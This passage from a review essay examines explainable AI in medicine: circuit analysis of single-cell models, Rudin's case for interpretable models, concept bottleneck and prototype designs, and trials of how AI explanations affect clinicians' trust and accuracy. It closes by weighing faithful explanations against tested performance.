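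Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, which has learned which genes are active together but little about which gene controls which. That is plausible, but the test was not very sensitive. On average, only about 2.5 features responded when a gene was suppressed, and the database of regulatory targets is far from complete.

The companion study traced how one feature affects another by switching off 120 Geneformer features and recording how thousands of features in later layers changed. It then did the same for 90 features in scGPT. In the main Geneformer experiment, among links where both features had biological labels, 52.9 percent joined features that shared a label. With an autoencoder trained on more tissues, the figure was 68.8 percent for the same cells, and using different cells barely changed it. How biologically sensible a circuit looks therefore depends partly on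 the autoencoder the researcher chose.

These links are measurements of the model, so they can be faithful even if cells work differently. To test them against biology, Kendiukhov converted them into predictions for 282,250 pairs of genes. In 56.4 percent of cases, the predicted direction matched the measured effect of disrupting the first gene. The predicted and measured sizes had almost no correlation (0.038).

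Even 56.4 percent agreement may overstate the success, because chance agreement is 50 percent only if increases and decreases are balanced. In the main Geneformer experiment, 80 percent of links had the same sign. If 80 percent of predictions and 60 percent of measured changes went in one direction, unrelated predictions would agree with the measurements 56 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). In another check, the predicted targets of 36 of 599 genes were significantly enriched for responsive genes, but about 30 would pass that threshold by chance. These results support treating the circuits as descriptions of the models and as a weak guide to gene regulation.

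### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that researchers should build models people can understand instead of explaining ones they can't. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would be a usable model, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it is wrong for one patient in ten, a doctor can't tell which patients those are and has reason to doubt every explanation.

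An explanation that matches the black box's outputs can still be unfaithful, because it can reach them from different inputs. In the hospital marker example, a rule based on patients' postcodes might reproduce most of the network's scores, even though the network never received a postcode. Another problem with heat maps is that they show where a network is sensitive but not what it does with that part of the image. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph.

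An interpretable model avoids these problems because its explanation is the calculation itself. Doctors already use hundreds of scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points for things like age and symptoms. A computer can learn such models from data by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01 and size measured by the number of rules, the computer adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. This search is much harder than training an ordinary network. Rudin also concedes that deciding what counts as interpretable in a given field takes expertise.

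Rudin rejects the common assumption that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful variables. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, they found and corrected errors in the data, and their most accurate final models were simple. Comparing methods only on a fixed dataset would miss the improvement that came from correcting the data.

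Rudin's argument is stronger against an explanation that stands in for the whole model than against a limited claim. For example, "Covering the marker lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.10" is exactly true of the marker network, even though it doesn't reproduce the network. Rudin also accepts that an explanation method would have exposed the reliance on the word "portable" that Zech and colleagues noticed in their X-ray network.

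An interpretable model can still be wrong about the disease. If a scoring system adds a point because someone ordered a lactate test, its calculation is fully visible, but the point reflects a clinician's concern rather than the patient's lactate level. A doctor can at least see the rule and question it.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that a doctor would recognise, then uses only those concept scores to make the final prediction. This creates a list of meaningful variables, which a medical image does not come with. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied this design to 36,369 knee radiographs, using scores for ten clinical concepts to predict the grade of osteoarthritis.

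Suppose the final step is

grade = 0.5 × narrowing of the joint + 0.3 × bone spurs

If the network scores narrowing as 1 but a radiologist sees that it should be 3, she can correct the score, which raises the grade by exactly 1. An ordinary heat map has no comparable score for her to correct.

Training usually balances two errors:

loss = error in the grade + λ × error in the concepts

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) acknowledges that its results depend heavily on λ, because a larger value holds the network more closely to the experts' concepts. With a small λ, the network can predict the grade more accurately by encoding other information in the concept scores, a problem known as leakage.

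For example, a network might score narrowing as 1.02 on films from one hospital and 0.98 on equally narrowed joints from another. A radiologist would read both scores as 1, and the concept error is only 0.02. A flexible second stage could still use the difference to infer the hospital, and use the hospital to predict the grade. The stated explanation, "mild narrowing", would then leave out part of what drove the prediction.

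Developers can check for leakage by rounding the concept scores to the values that doctors use and running the second stage again. If accuracy falls sharply, the discarded decimals probably carried extra information. Even with rounding, the network could still detect narrowing from the hospital marker, so the final calculation would be readable but the concept score would rest on a shortcut.

The pathology model of Sun and colleagues uses CONCH, a pretrained model that links tissue images with text, to score each patch for concepts in words, so nobody has to label the concepts by hand. In early tests, patches of fat cells scored highly for "fibrous tissue". The researchers had a pathologist check five high-scoring patches for each concept and removed the concepts that didn't fit. This should catch gross errors, but five patches are too few to tell whether a concept's scores are accurate on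 unusual tissue.

A conventional attention network first selects which patches to use. The model then adds up weighted concept scores, so each concept's contribution to the prediction is exact. The explanation can show a pathologist how the selected patches led to the prediction, but not why the network excluded the others.

### Prototypes and additive models

A prototype model explains a prediction by comparison with stored examples. It learns a set of typical patches from training images and scores a new image by how closely its regions match them:

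z = b + Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ

The score sⱼ is the similarity between prototype j and the region of the new image that matches it best, wⱼ is that prototype's weight, and b is a constant. A radiologist might see a patch of the patient's lung beside a stored patch of pneumonia, along with the points the match added.

The points are exact, but the picture may not show what the network matched. The network compares lists of internal numbers, and two patches may be close because both are blurry or come from the same scanner, even though the radiologist sees two cloudy lungs. A region's numbers can also depend on pixels outside the displayed patch, as with Grad-CAM. To find out what a prototype responds to, developers would have to edit the image, for instance by removing the cloudiness but keeping the blur, and measure the match again. The readable design was meant to make such tests unnecessary.

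An additive model gives each part of the input its own contribution and sums them. In a DNA model of this kind, each small sub-network looks for one pattern, and nothing else mixes their outputs. For the two-motif example, the raw score could be

z = b + 10x₁ + 10x₂

followed by the usual conversion to a probability. With b = −15, one motif gives a probability of about 0.01 and both give 0.99, so both are needed. With b = −5, either motif alone gives 0.99. Integrated gradients and Shapley values gave the same scores for both rules, but anyone who reads this model's constant can tell them apart. Unlike the surrogates that researchers fit to a trained network, this model makes the prediction itself, so the readable account leaves no part of the score unexplained.

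It can't represent a rule such as "A helps only when it lies just before B" unless someone adds a separate detector for that arrangement. The sub-networks also need checking, because one meant to detect the SP1 motif might respond to GC-rich DNA in general. Its contribution to the prediction would then be exact but mislabeled.

Sun and colleagues describe an additive model for pathology slides that splits the prediction exactly among regions, so each region's score is its actual contribution, which an attention weight may not match. They note that the output is still a heat map, so a pathologist can see which regions affected the prediction but not which features of the tissue did.

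### What readability costs in accuracy

On some medical images, interpretable-by-design models seem to lose little accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports competitive accuracy on the knee radiographs. Sun and colleagues' model achieved accuracy and area under the curve above 0.9 on two public pathology datasets, Camelyon16 and PANDA, about the same as conventional models. Pathologists already know what to look for in both tasks. The loss may be greater when the signs have no name, as when a network predicts a gene mutation from a slide.

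In genomics, the drawbacks of using an interpretable model depend on the task. Linear models that add up the effects of a person's variants have predicted differences in expression between people better than Enformer and AlphaGenome, but they can't score new variants, which is often why researchers use DNA networks.

Reading a single internal feature also has a small drawback, as Evo 2's prophage feature showed. Leaving out interactions between motifs probably has a larger one. But SQUID's output curve recovered much of what a purely additive surrogate missed, so a DNA model that sums readable contributions and passes the total through a suitable curve might keep much of the accuracy, except where the order and spacing of motifs matter.

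## How do explanations change clinicians' trust and accuracy?

Few doctors will test a network themselves before using it. They decide whether to follow its advice based on a score, a heat map or a written explanation. Researchers have studied this decision with practising clinicians, medical students and lay people. Explanations often make people more likely to follow advice, which helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong.

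### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust can mean what people report, such as how strongly they agree with "I trust the algorithm", or what they do with the advice. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) calls the attitude trust and the behaviour reliance. The two can differ. In earlier work by Gaube and colleagues, as described in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway.

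When the advice is a number, researchers can measure reliance by how far someone moves towards it:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer judges from a scan that a pregnancy is at 30 weeks, the model estimates 34, and she revises her estimate to 33. Her weight of advice is 3/4 = 0.75, because she moved three of the four weeks toward the model's estimate.

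This doesn't show whether she was right to move. Appropriate reliance also takes account of whether the advice was right:

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose the advice is right in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor who always follows it relies on it appropriately 80 times. Another doctor follows 72 of the 80 right recommendations and overrides 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she relies on it appropriately 84 times. She may still get some of those 12 cases wrong by replacing one wrong diagnosis with another.

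### Heat maps of a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice when a model relies on a shortcut. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

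Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia.

Without AI, clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help clinicians recover.

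The maps of the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In the hospital marker example, a map like this would reveal the fault. Here, a doctor who saw a bright patch over bone would have to work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and age as a sign of pneumonia. Developers who already suspected a shortcut have used maps more successfully, but they could examine many films and run further tests, while these clinicians had only nine cases.

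### Right advice and wrong advice

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of explanations separately for right and wrong advice. The researchers asked 257 students in the clinical years of a Chinese medical school to choose drugs for 15 patients. For each patient, students divided 100 points among five drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. About half of the students also saw a written explanation. The advice was right 73 percent of the time, while the students averaged 62 percent on similar questions without help.

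Accuracy here means the share of points that a student gave to the correct drug. When the advice was right, explanations raised accuracy from 87.4 to 93.7 percent, a gain of 6.3 points (95 percent interval 4.9 to 7.7). When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy from 14.3 to 9.4 percent, a loss of 4.9 points (1.8 to 8.0). The average effect was a gain:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

If both effects stayed the same, explanations would improve average accuracy whenever the advice was right more than 44 percent of the time (4.9 / 11.2). This calculation counts all errors equally, although some medical errors are more serious than others.

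The average also hides large differences between students who were initially right and those who were initially wrong:

| Student's first choice | AI advice | Final accuracy without explanation | Final accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations helped students most when they corrected a mistake and did the most harm when they led students to abandon a correct answer. Even without an explanation, students who had started with the right drug gave it only about a third of their points after receiving wrong advice.

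Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate a student must have believed the AI was to justify her change of mind. If she first gives a drug a probability p, and an AI that is right with probability μ recommends it, she should move to

p × μ / [p × μ + (1 − p) × (1 − μ) / 4]

The formula includes a 4 because it assumes a wrong recommendation is equally likely to be any of the four wrong drugs. With p at 0.30 and μ at 0.73, the new probability is 0.82. A student who moves to 0.90 instead acts as if the AI were right 84 percent of the time.

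With explanations, students acted on average as if the AI were 88 percent accurate when it was right and 79 percent accurate when it was wrong. Without them, the figures were 84 and 76 percent. Khanna and colleagues count anything above 73 percent as over-reliance. This threshold seems too strict for advice with an explanation, because the explanation may remind a student of a relevant fact that justifies a larger change, such as the target level for cholesterol. The fall in accuracy after wrong advice is better evidence of harm because it doesn't depend on this calculation.

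Khanna and colleagues also tested whether showing the AI's uncertainty would protect students, using advice such as "70% B, 30% A". Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points in this format and by 3.1 points when the AI named a single drug. They conclude that probabilities made the harm worse. But the standard errors were 2.4 and 2.1 points, so the 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2 and could easily be due to chance. The results still suggest that showing probabilities is not a reliable safeguard.

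### Boxes, text and step-by-step reasoning

The kind of explanation also matters, though clinicians may not notice its effect. In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. The advice came with either a local explanation (a box around the suspicious area) or a global one (similar X-rays from earlier patients).

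According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to the advice when it came with local explanations. Physicians also placed more "simple trust", as Prinster and colleagues call it, in local explanations, whether the advice was right or wrong, though this result only just reached statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.048). There was no evidence that the type of explanation changed physicians' confidence in their diagnoses or how useful they found the AI, so a questionnaire alone might have missed the effect of explanation type on their decisions.

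Clinicians can even say they prefer the explanations that help them less. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 20 X-rays with AI advice alone, 20 with advice and a heat map, 20 with advice and a written explanation, and 20 with all three. The advice was right 70 percent of the time.

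Participants liked the written explanations best and the heat maps least. They thought the model with heat maps was 17 percent less accurate than the model with text, although the same network made the predictions for both. Averaged over all cases, participants' own accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, though, they were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both.

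Three radiologists also rated how much of the clinical information in each explanation was correct. When the AI's advice was wrong, a largely correct explanation misled people. For example, the AI might wrongly suggest bleeding in the lungs but correctly describe cloudy areas in them. A poor explanation of wrong advice helped people notice the error. When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, text and heat maps together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone.

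Written explanations did better in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 published cases. The radiologists worked alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The table shows each GPT-4 group's gain in accuracy over radiologists working alone and how often the group followed GPT-4's diagnosis (its first choice, for the list).

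| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain in points (95% interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

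Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot and correct the model's errors. The table supports this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not with the short answer. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with the short answer and with step-by-step reasoning. Its advantage over the short answer came from radiologists following correct diagnoses more often, even when the explanation contained mistakes.

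GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format kept its advantage over the short answer when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant benefit when they used only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong. That analysis left out the cases where the format might matter most, so it doesn't settle whether the format itself helps. The figures for wrong advice also come from only four to seven cases per format.

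These trials disagree partly because the advice was right more often in some than in others. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, so a format that made radiologists follow its advice more often was likely to raise their accuracy. The same format could lower accuracy with a weaker model.

### Does expertise protect people?

Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, led by Orson Xu, that tested lay people and primary care clinicians on images of skin. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous. Clinicians had the harder task of listing the skin diseases that could explain an image. Both groups saw AI predictions with only a confidence level, or with similar images, a heat map or a language model's explanation.

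Every kind of assistance made lay people more accurate, mainly by helping them recognise harmless moles. They improved largely by deferring to the AI, and wrong advice hurt them more than right advice helped. They deferred most when given the language model's explanations, which also made them more confident in their wrong answers. Vague or generic explanations were the most convincing.

Clinicians resisted wrong advice and did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. Of the explanations, the language model's helped them least. Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but expertise may not account for the whole difference, because the two groups did different tasks. Lay people answered a yes-or-no question and could simply copy the AI, while clinicians listed several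 diseases and had more room to add their own ideas.

In the other trials, experience did not reliably protect people from being misled. The radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues averaged almost 14 years of experience, yet those who saw a list of diagnoses followed the first one 80 percent of the time when both it and its explanation were wrong. Practising clinicians also lost accuracy with the biased models of Jabbour and colleagues. The cause of respiratory failure is often hard to determine, and a doctor with no firm diagnosis may be as open to persuasion as a student.

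Experience may matter more in determining who benefits from correct advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports that in another study by Gaube and colleagues, less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. Students at the same level of training showed a similar pattern in the trial by Khanna and colleagues, since those who started with the wrong answer had the most to gain.

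Asking people to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice might help, but it probably doesn't protect them enough unless they have good reason to be confident in their answer. In the skin study, people deferred more when they saw the explanation before making their own diagnosis. In the drug trial, students always answered first, but explanations of wrong advice still moved many of them away from the right drug.

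### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

Clinicians with similar training can react quite differently to the same explanations. Nicolson and colleagues at Oxford asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Each person judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart: without AI, with a model's estimate, and with the estimate plus an explanation. The explanation came from a prototype model, which showed similar parts of training images from fetuses of known age.

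The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate (p = 0.008) and to 14.3 with the explanation (p = 0.6). The second drop could easily be chance, and explanations always came last, so practice may also have contributed. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the group would have done better by copying its estimates.

With explanations, error fell for six people, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One person whose error rose by 4.4 days wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and her agreement with the model fell from 97 to 69 percent. Another person's agreement rose from 49 to 98 percent, and their error fell by 7.1 days.

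Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. People who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to improve (the correlation between that rating and the change in error was −0.74). Clinicians may therefore be able to judge whether explanations help them in some settings, but ten people are too few to establish this, and other studies have found such ratings unreliable.

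Explanations slightly increased people's confidence in their own estimates, but did not significantly change reported trust or reliance. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8 to 69.2 percent, which was also not significant. Nicolson and colleagues count moving towards the model as appropriate if the model was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate. This definition can classify a sensible decision as over-reliance. Suppose the true age is 200 days, the clinician first says 190 and the model says 212. Moving halfway, to 201, reduces her error from 10 days to 1, but counts as over-reliance because the model's error was 12 days.

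### What breaks trust

Interviews can help explain why clinicians reject advice. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 16 clinicians in China who used AICare, a system that predicts risk in patients with kidney failure or the risk of preterm birth. AICare showed the patient's risk over time, the factors that contributed most to it, and a summary written by a language model.

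Clinicians reported more confidence in their decisions with AICare than without it, averaging 3.71 out of 5 compared with 3.29 (p = 0.018). Accuracy was measurable for only eight of them, and its rise from 62.5 to 72.5 percent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). Clinicians may therefore have become more confident without making more accurate decisions.

Clinicians lost the most trust when the system contradicted medical knowledge. A chief physician lost trust when it ranked cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, highly in a context where she thought it made no sense. Another objected when the written summary flagged "digestive system disease" although the patient's record had a zero for it. Others doubted the weight the system gave to uric acid or how it filled in missing values. Clinicians also withheld trust because the system could not detect what they noticed at the bedside,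 such as swelling or a subtle change in mental state.

An unexpected explanation did not always put people off. One doctor, who usually watched albumin and potassium, said the system's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone "opened up my thinking" and would prompt her to check the literature.

Nearly all of these reactions concern plausibility. The absence of a disease can legitimately change a risk score, because an attribution compares the patient with others who may have it. So although the zero for digestive disease looks absurd as a reason for concern, the attribution could have been faithful and the language model could have described it badly.

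In the screen recordings of nine senior and three junior clinicians, the seniors inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the juniors. They compared the explanation with the patient's data and their own knowledge, which can expose an implausible claim but doesn't show what the model used.

### The missing comparison

Most of these trials compared an explanation with no explanation, or one format with another, and none compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. If accuracy rises, the explanation may have helped by showing what the model used, by reminding the doctor of a relevant fact, or by making her more willing to follow a good model.

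Faithfulness could not apply in some trials because the AI was simulated. In the study by Prinster and colleagues, for example, the assistant's boxes had no real computation to describe. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Too much trust in AI?*, the researchers made the boxes more precise when the assistant's stated confidence was high. Simulated AI is fairly common in this field. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, by Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), included 82 user studies and excluded 19 others because their AI was simulated.

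Other trials used real models but never checked the explanations against the models. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 28 clinicians increasing amounts of information about AI advice on breast ultrasound images and found that more explanation did not always improve trust or accuracy. One network outlined the tumour and another classified the image, so even a correct outline might not show what the classifier relied on.

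The trial by Kayser and colleagues comes closest to testing faithfulness, because it varied the quality of explanations as well as their format. But the radiologists rated whether the explanations were clinically correct, which Kayser and colleagues state is different from faithfulness. Their system predicted a finding and then wrote a justification, which it had learned to do from radiologists' reports, so even a correct justification may not reflect how the system made its prediction.

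Jabbour and colleagues tested maps that pointed to a real fault in the model. To test faithfulness directly, they would also have needed a group that saw reassuring but false maps of the same biased model.

A trial could compare three groups of doctors using a network whose faults researchers know. Suppose a pneumonia network reads 100 chest X-rays. It relies on the lungs in 60 of them and is right on 54, and it relies on the hospital marker in the other 40 and is right on 20. One group would see the network's advice with maps that faithfully show what it relied on. The second would see the advice with maps that always highlight a plausible area of lung, and the third would see only the advice.

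A doctor with faithful maps might follow the advice whenever the map highlights the lungs and read the other 40 films herself. If she reads 75 percent of those correctly, she gets 54 + 30 = 84 films right in total. With the unfaithful maps, she would have no reason to doubt any of the predictions, and following them all would get 74 films right. Experience with biased models suggests that doctors might not use faithful maps this well, so the trial would need to measure what they do.

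Researchers could check each map before the trial by covering the highlighted area and rerunning the network. The faithful and unfaithful maps should have similar colours, sizes and smoothness, but should not look equally plausible on every film, because then doctors could not benefit from the faithful ones. Another group of doctors could see maps from other patients with the same predicted finding, to test whether any typical-looking map changes decisions.

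A similar trial could use language models' written explanations. Matton and colleagues calculate faithfulness scores for individual questions, which could help researchers sort explanations into more and less faithful groups. The researchers would need to compare explanations of the same question, because a difference between groups could otherwise reflect the questions' topics. For example, Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited symptom changed the answer 19.2 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for a cited anatomical finding.

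Such a trial would need to be large, because the most important decisions are those where the advice is wrong. Suppose doctors follow wrong advice about half the time, and faithful explanations change this by 5 points. A standard calculation for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference gives

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,600

wrong-advice decisions in each group. If every doctor read 40 films and the advice was wrong on 10, that would take 160 doctors per group, and more in practice because decisions by the same doctor are not independent. Khanna and colleagues had just over 500 such decisions in each group.

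## Should clinical trust rest on explanations or on tested performance?

Without a trial comparing faithful and unfaithful explanations, the case for basing clinical trust on faithfulness rests mostly on argument. Opponents of this view hold that doctors should trust a model because it did well in tests, just as they trust a drug.

### From faithfulness to trust

The argument for faithfulness has three premises:

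1. A clinician accepts or overrides advice partly because of the reason that comes with it.
2. She takes that reason as a report of how the model reached its advice.
3. If the model did not use the reason, the reason is no evidence that this advice is right.

If all three hold, an unfaithful explanation misleads her even when the advice is correct. Mattioli and Pelillo take roughly this view, and add that trust in medical AI has several levels. Patients trust doctors to interpret the AI responsibly, doctors trust the AI, and hospitals trust that it meets professional standards. A false explanation from the AI can therefore reach a patient who cannot check it.

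The first premise is false when a clinician relies on the model's track record and ignores the explanation. Clinicians in the skin study did best when they saw only the prediction.

An explanation can justify following a model's advice, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached that advice, when the doctor can check it herself. Suppose a language model advises against a drug because it interacts with the warfarin a patient is taking. The doctor can look up the interaction and find warfarin on the chart, so the advice is sound whatever happened inside the model. A heat map can also prompt her to look at part of a chest X-ray and see the pneumonia there. But then she is relying on her own judgment, and a model is most useful when she can't reach the answer alone.

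The third premise is wrong in some cases because an explanation can be informative without being faithful. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and its explanations look sensible to the doctor for 90 percent of the right predictions and 90 percent of the wrong ones. A sensible explanation then leaves the chance that the prediction is right at 80 percent. If only 30 percent of the wrong predictions came with a sensible explanation, the doctor would see sensible explanations for 72 right predictions and 6 wrong ones, so the chance would rise to 92 percent (72 / 78).

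An explanation helps a clinician catch errors if it looks wrong more often for incorrect predictions than for correct ones, even if it is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system, which highlighted punctuation when it was wrong, would help her although its explanations were unfaithful. If a network relied on the hospital marker in every film, faithful heat maps would highlight the marker whether the prediction was right or wrong, so they would not help her identify errors. In practice, a heat map's concentration on the chest predicted errors less well than the network's own confidence.

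These exceptions weaken the argument but don't refute it. If developers chose an explanation method because its output looks convincing, there is no particular reason to expect the output to look worse when the model is wrong. Faithfulness gives some reason to expect a difference, though someone still has to measure it.

### The case for tested performance

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) writes that critics of opaque models want a system to justify its recommendation by showing how it follows from causal relationships in the body and the principles of medicine. London replies that medicine itself often fails this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both because the drugs worked. Doctors can even harm patients if a convincing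 theory leads them to believe that a treatment must work when it doesn't.

London would therefore put accuracy ahead of explanation and have regulators limit each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be reliable. The standard he rejects is more demanding than faithfulness, since an attribution can faithfully show which pixels a network used without linking them to any theory of disease. Someone could accept his argument about drugs and still want faithful attribution maps for finding a network's faults.

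In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that explanations can't show that an individual decision is right. They describe an "interpretability gap", meaning that a person still has to decide what an explanation means. If a heat map highlights part of a lung, the network might have used a cloudy patch, the edge of the heart or a texture left by the scanner, but doctors tend to assume that it used whatever they would have used. The researchers think explanations can help developers audit a model or discover something new. They want thorough validation, including at other hospitals, to provide the reassurance that people seek from explanations.

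HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a related point from Babic, Cohen and colleagues. The post-hoc explanations they discuss come from a second, readable function that approximates the black box's outputs, while the black box still makes the decisions. Like Rudin's objection, their point applies better to a surrogate such as LIME than to occlusion.

In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose treating clinical AI as a measuring instrument. They argue that a system should start with alerts and move on to recommendations, earning each increase in authority through evidence of stable performance. They also keep a role for explanation, because they want doctors to be able to trace which data led to an important recommendation.

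### What validation can miss

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a network's input changes with the scanner, the staff and the mix of patients. The pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues lost accuracy at new hospitals. London can reply that hospitals should test a model locally and restrict its use if it fails. That is a good answer if the hospital has enough cases with known outcomes and repeats the test when something changes.

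Even an accurate model can be dangerous if people use it for the wrong decision. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. One of the models, a readable set of rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because patients with asthma had been going straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment improved their chances. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger. The researchers decided not to use a more accurate neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern and they couldn't read it.

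Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, since they had received the same care. By London's standard, the hospital would have needed to test the model on the decision to send patients home, which is a different task from predicting deaths under existing care. A careful trial would probably have found the danger, but reading the model's rule about asthma revealed it sooner and without putting anyone at risk. A faithful attribution could also have shown asthma lowering the score, while one that favoured plausible reasons might have hidden this.

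Defenders of explanation also point to unusual patients. Suppose a model that predicts kidney failure is right for 950 of 1,000 test patients, but for only 10 of the 20 who have lost a lot of muscle. Creatinine comes from muscle, so these patients can have a reassuring level even when their kidneys are failing. Their 10 errors are a fifth of the model's total, but nobody will notice the pattern unless the records include muscle loss. Even then, 20 patients are too few for a precise estimate of the model's accuracy in this group. A doctor who sees that a low risk score came mainly from creatinine can take into account that her patient has lost muscle.

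However, nobody has tested the explanation on such patients either. In this case, the doctor can simply enter a higher creatinine level and rerun the model to see directly how much the score depends on creatinine.

Another argument is that doctors owe patients reasons. For many decisions, a doctor can give a reason without explaining the model, such as by telling a patient how often the test finds cancers like hers. Such a reason is less helpful to someone who wants to challenge a decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't contest unfair or mistaken decisions if they don't know why a system made them.

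An unfaithful explanation can hide an error that affects a patient's care. Suppose an emergency triage system gives a patient low priority because her record wrongly omits her heart disease, but its explanation mentions only her age. She can confirm that her age is correct, but that won't lead her to the error. An accuracy figure wouldn't reveal it either.

Mattioli and Pelillo describe two philosophical replies to London. Herzog argues that trust needs justification, transparency and accountability as well as accuracy. Boge and Mosig want medical AI to meet the standards of scientific explanation by offering causal hypotheses that a test could disprove. Most current heat maps would not meet those standards, so Boge and Mosig's reply partly supports Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism.

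*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' working knowledge of a model, make clinicians more accurate and help them justify their decisions. Trials with clinicians give mixed support to the claim about accuracy. Using an approximate explanation to justify a decision is riskier, because a doctor can end up writing something false in a patient's notes, such as that the AI based its advice on a shadow in the left lung when it didn't.

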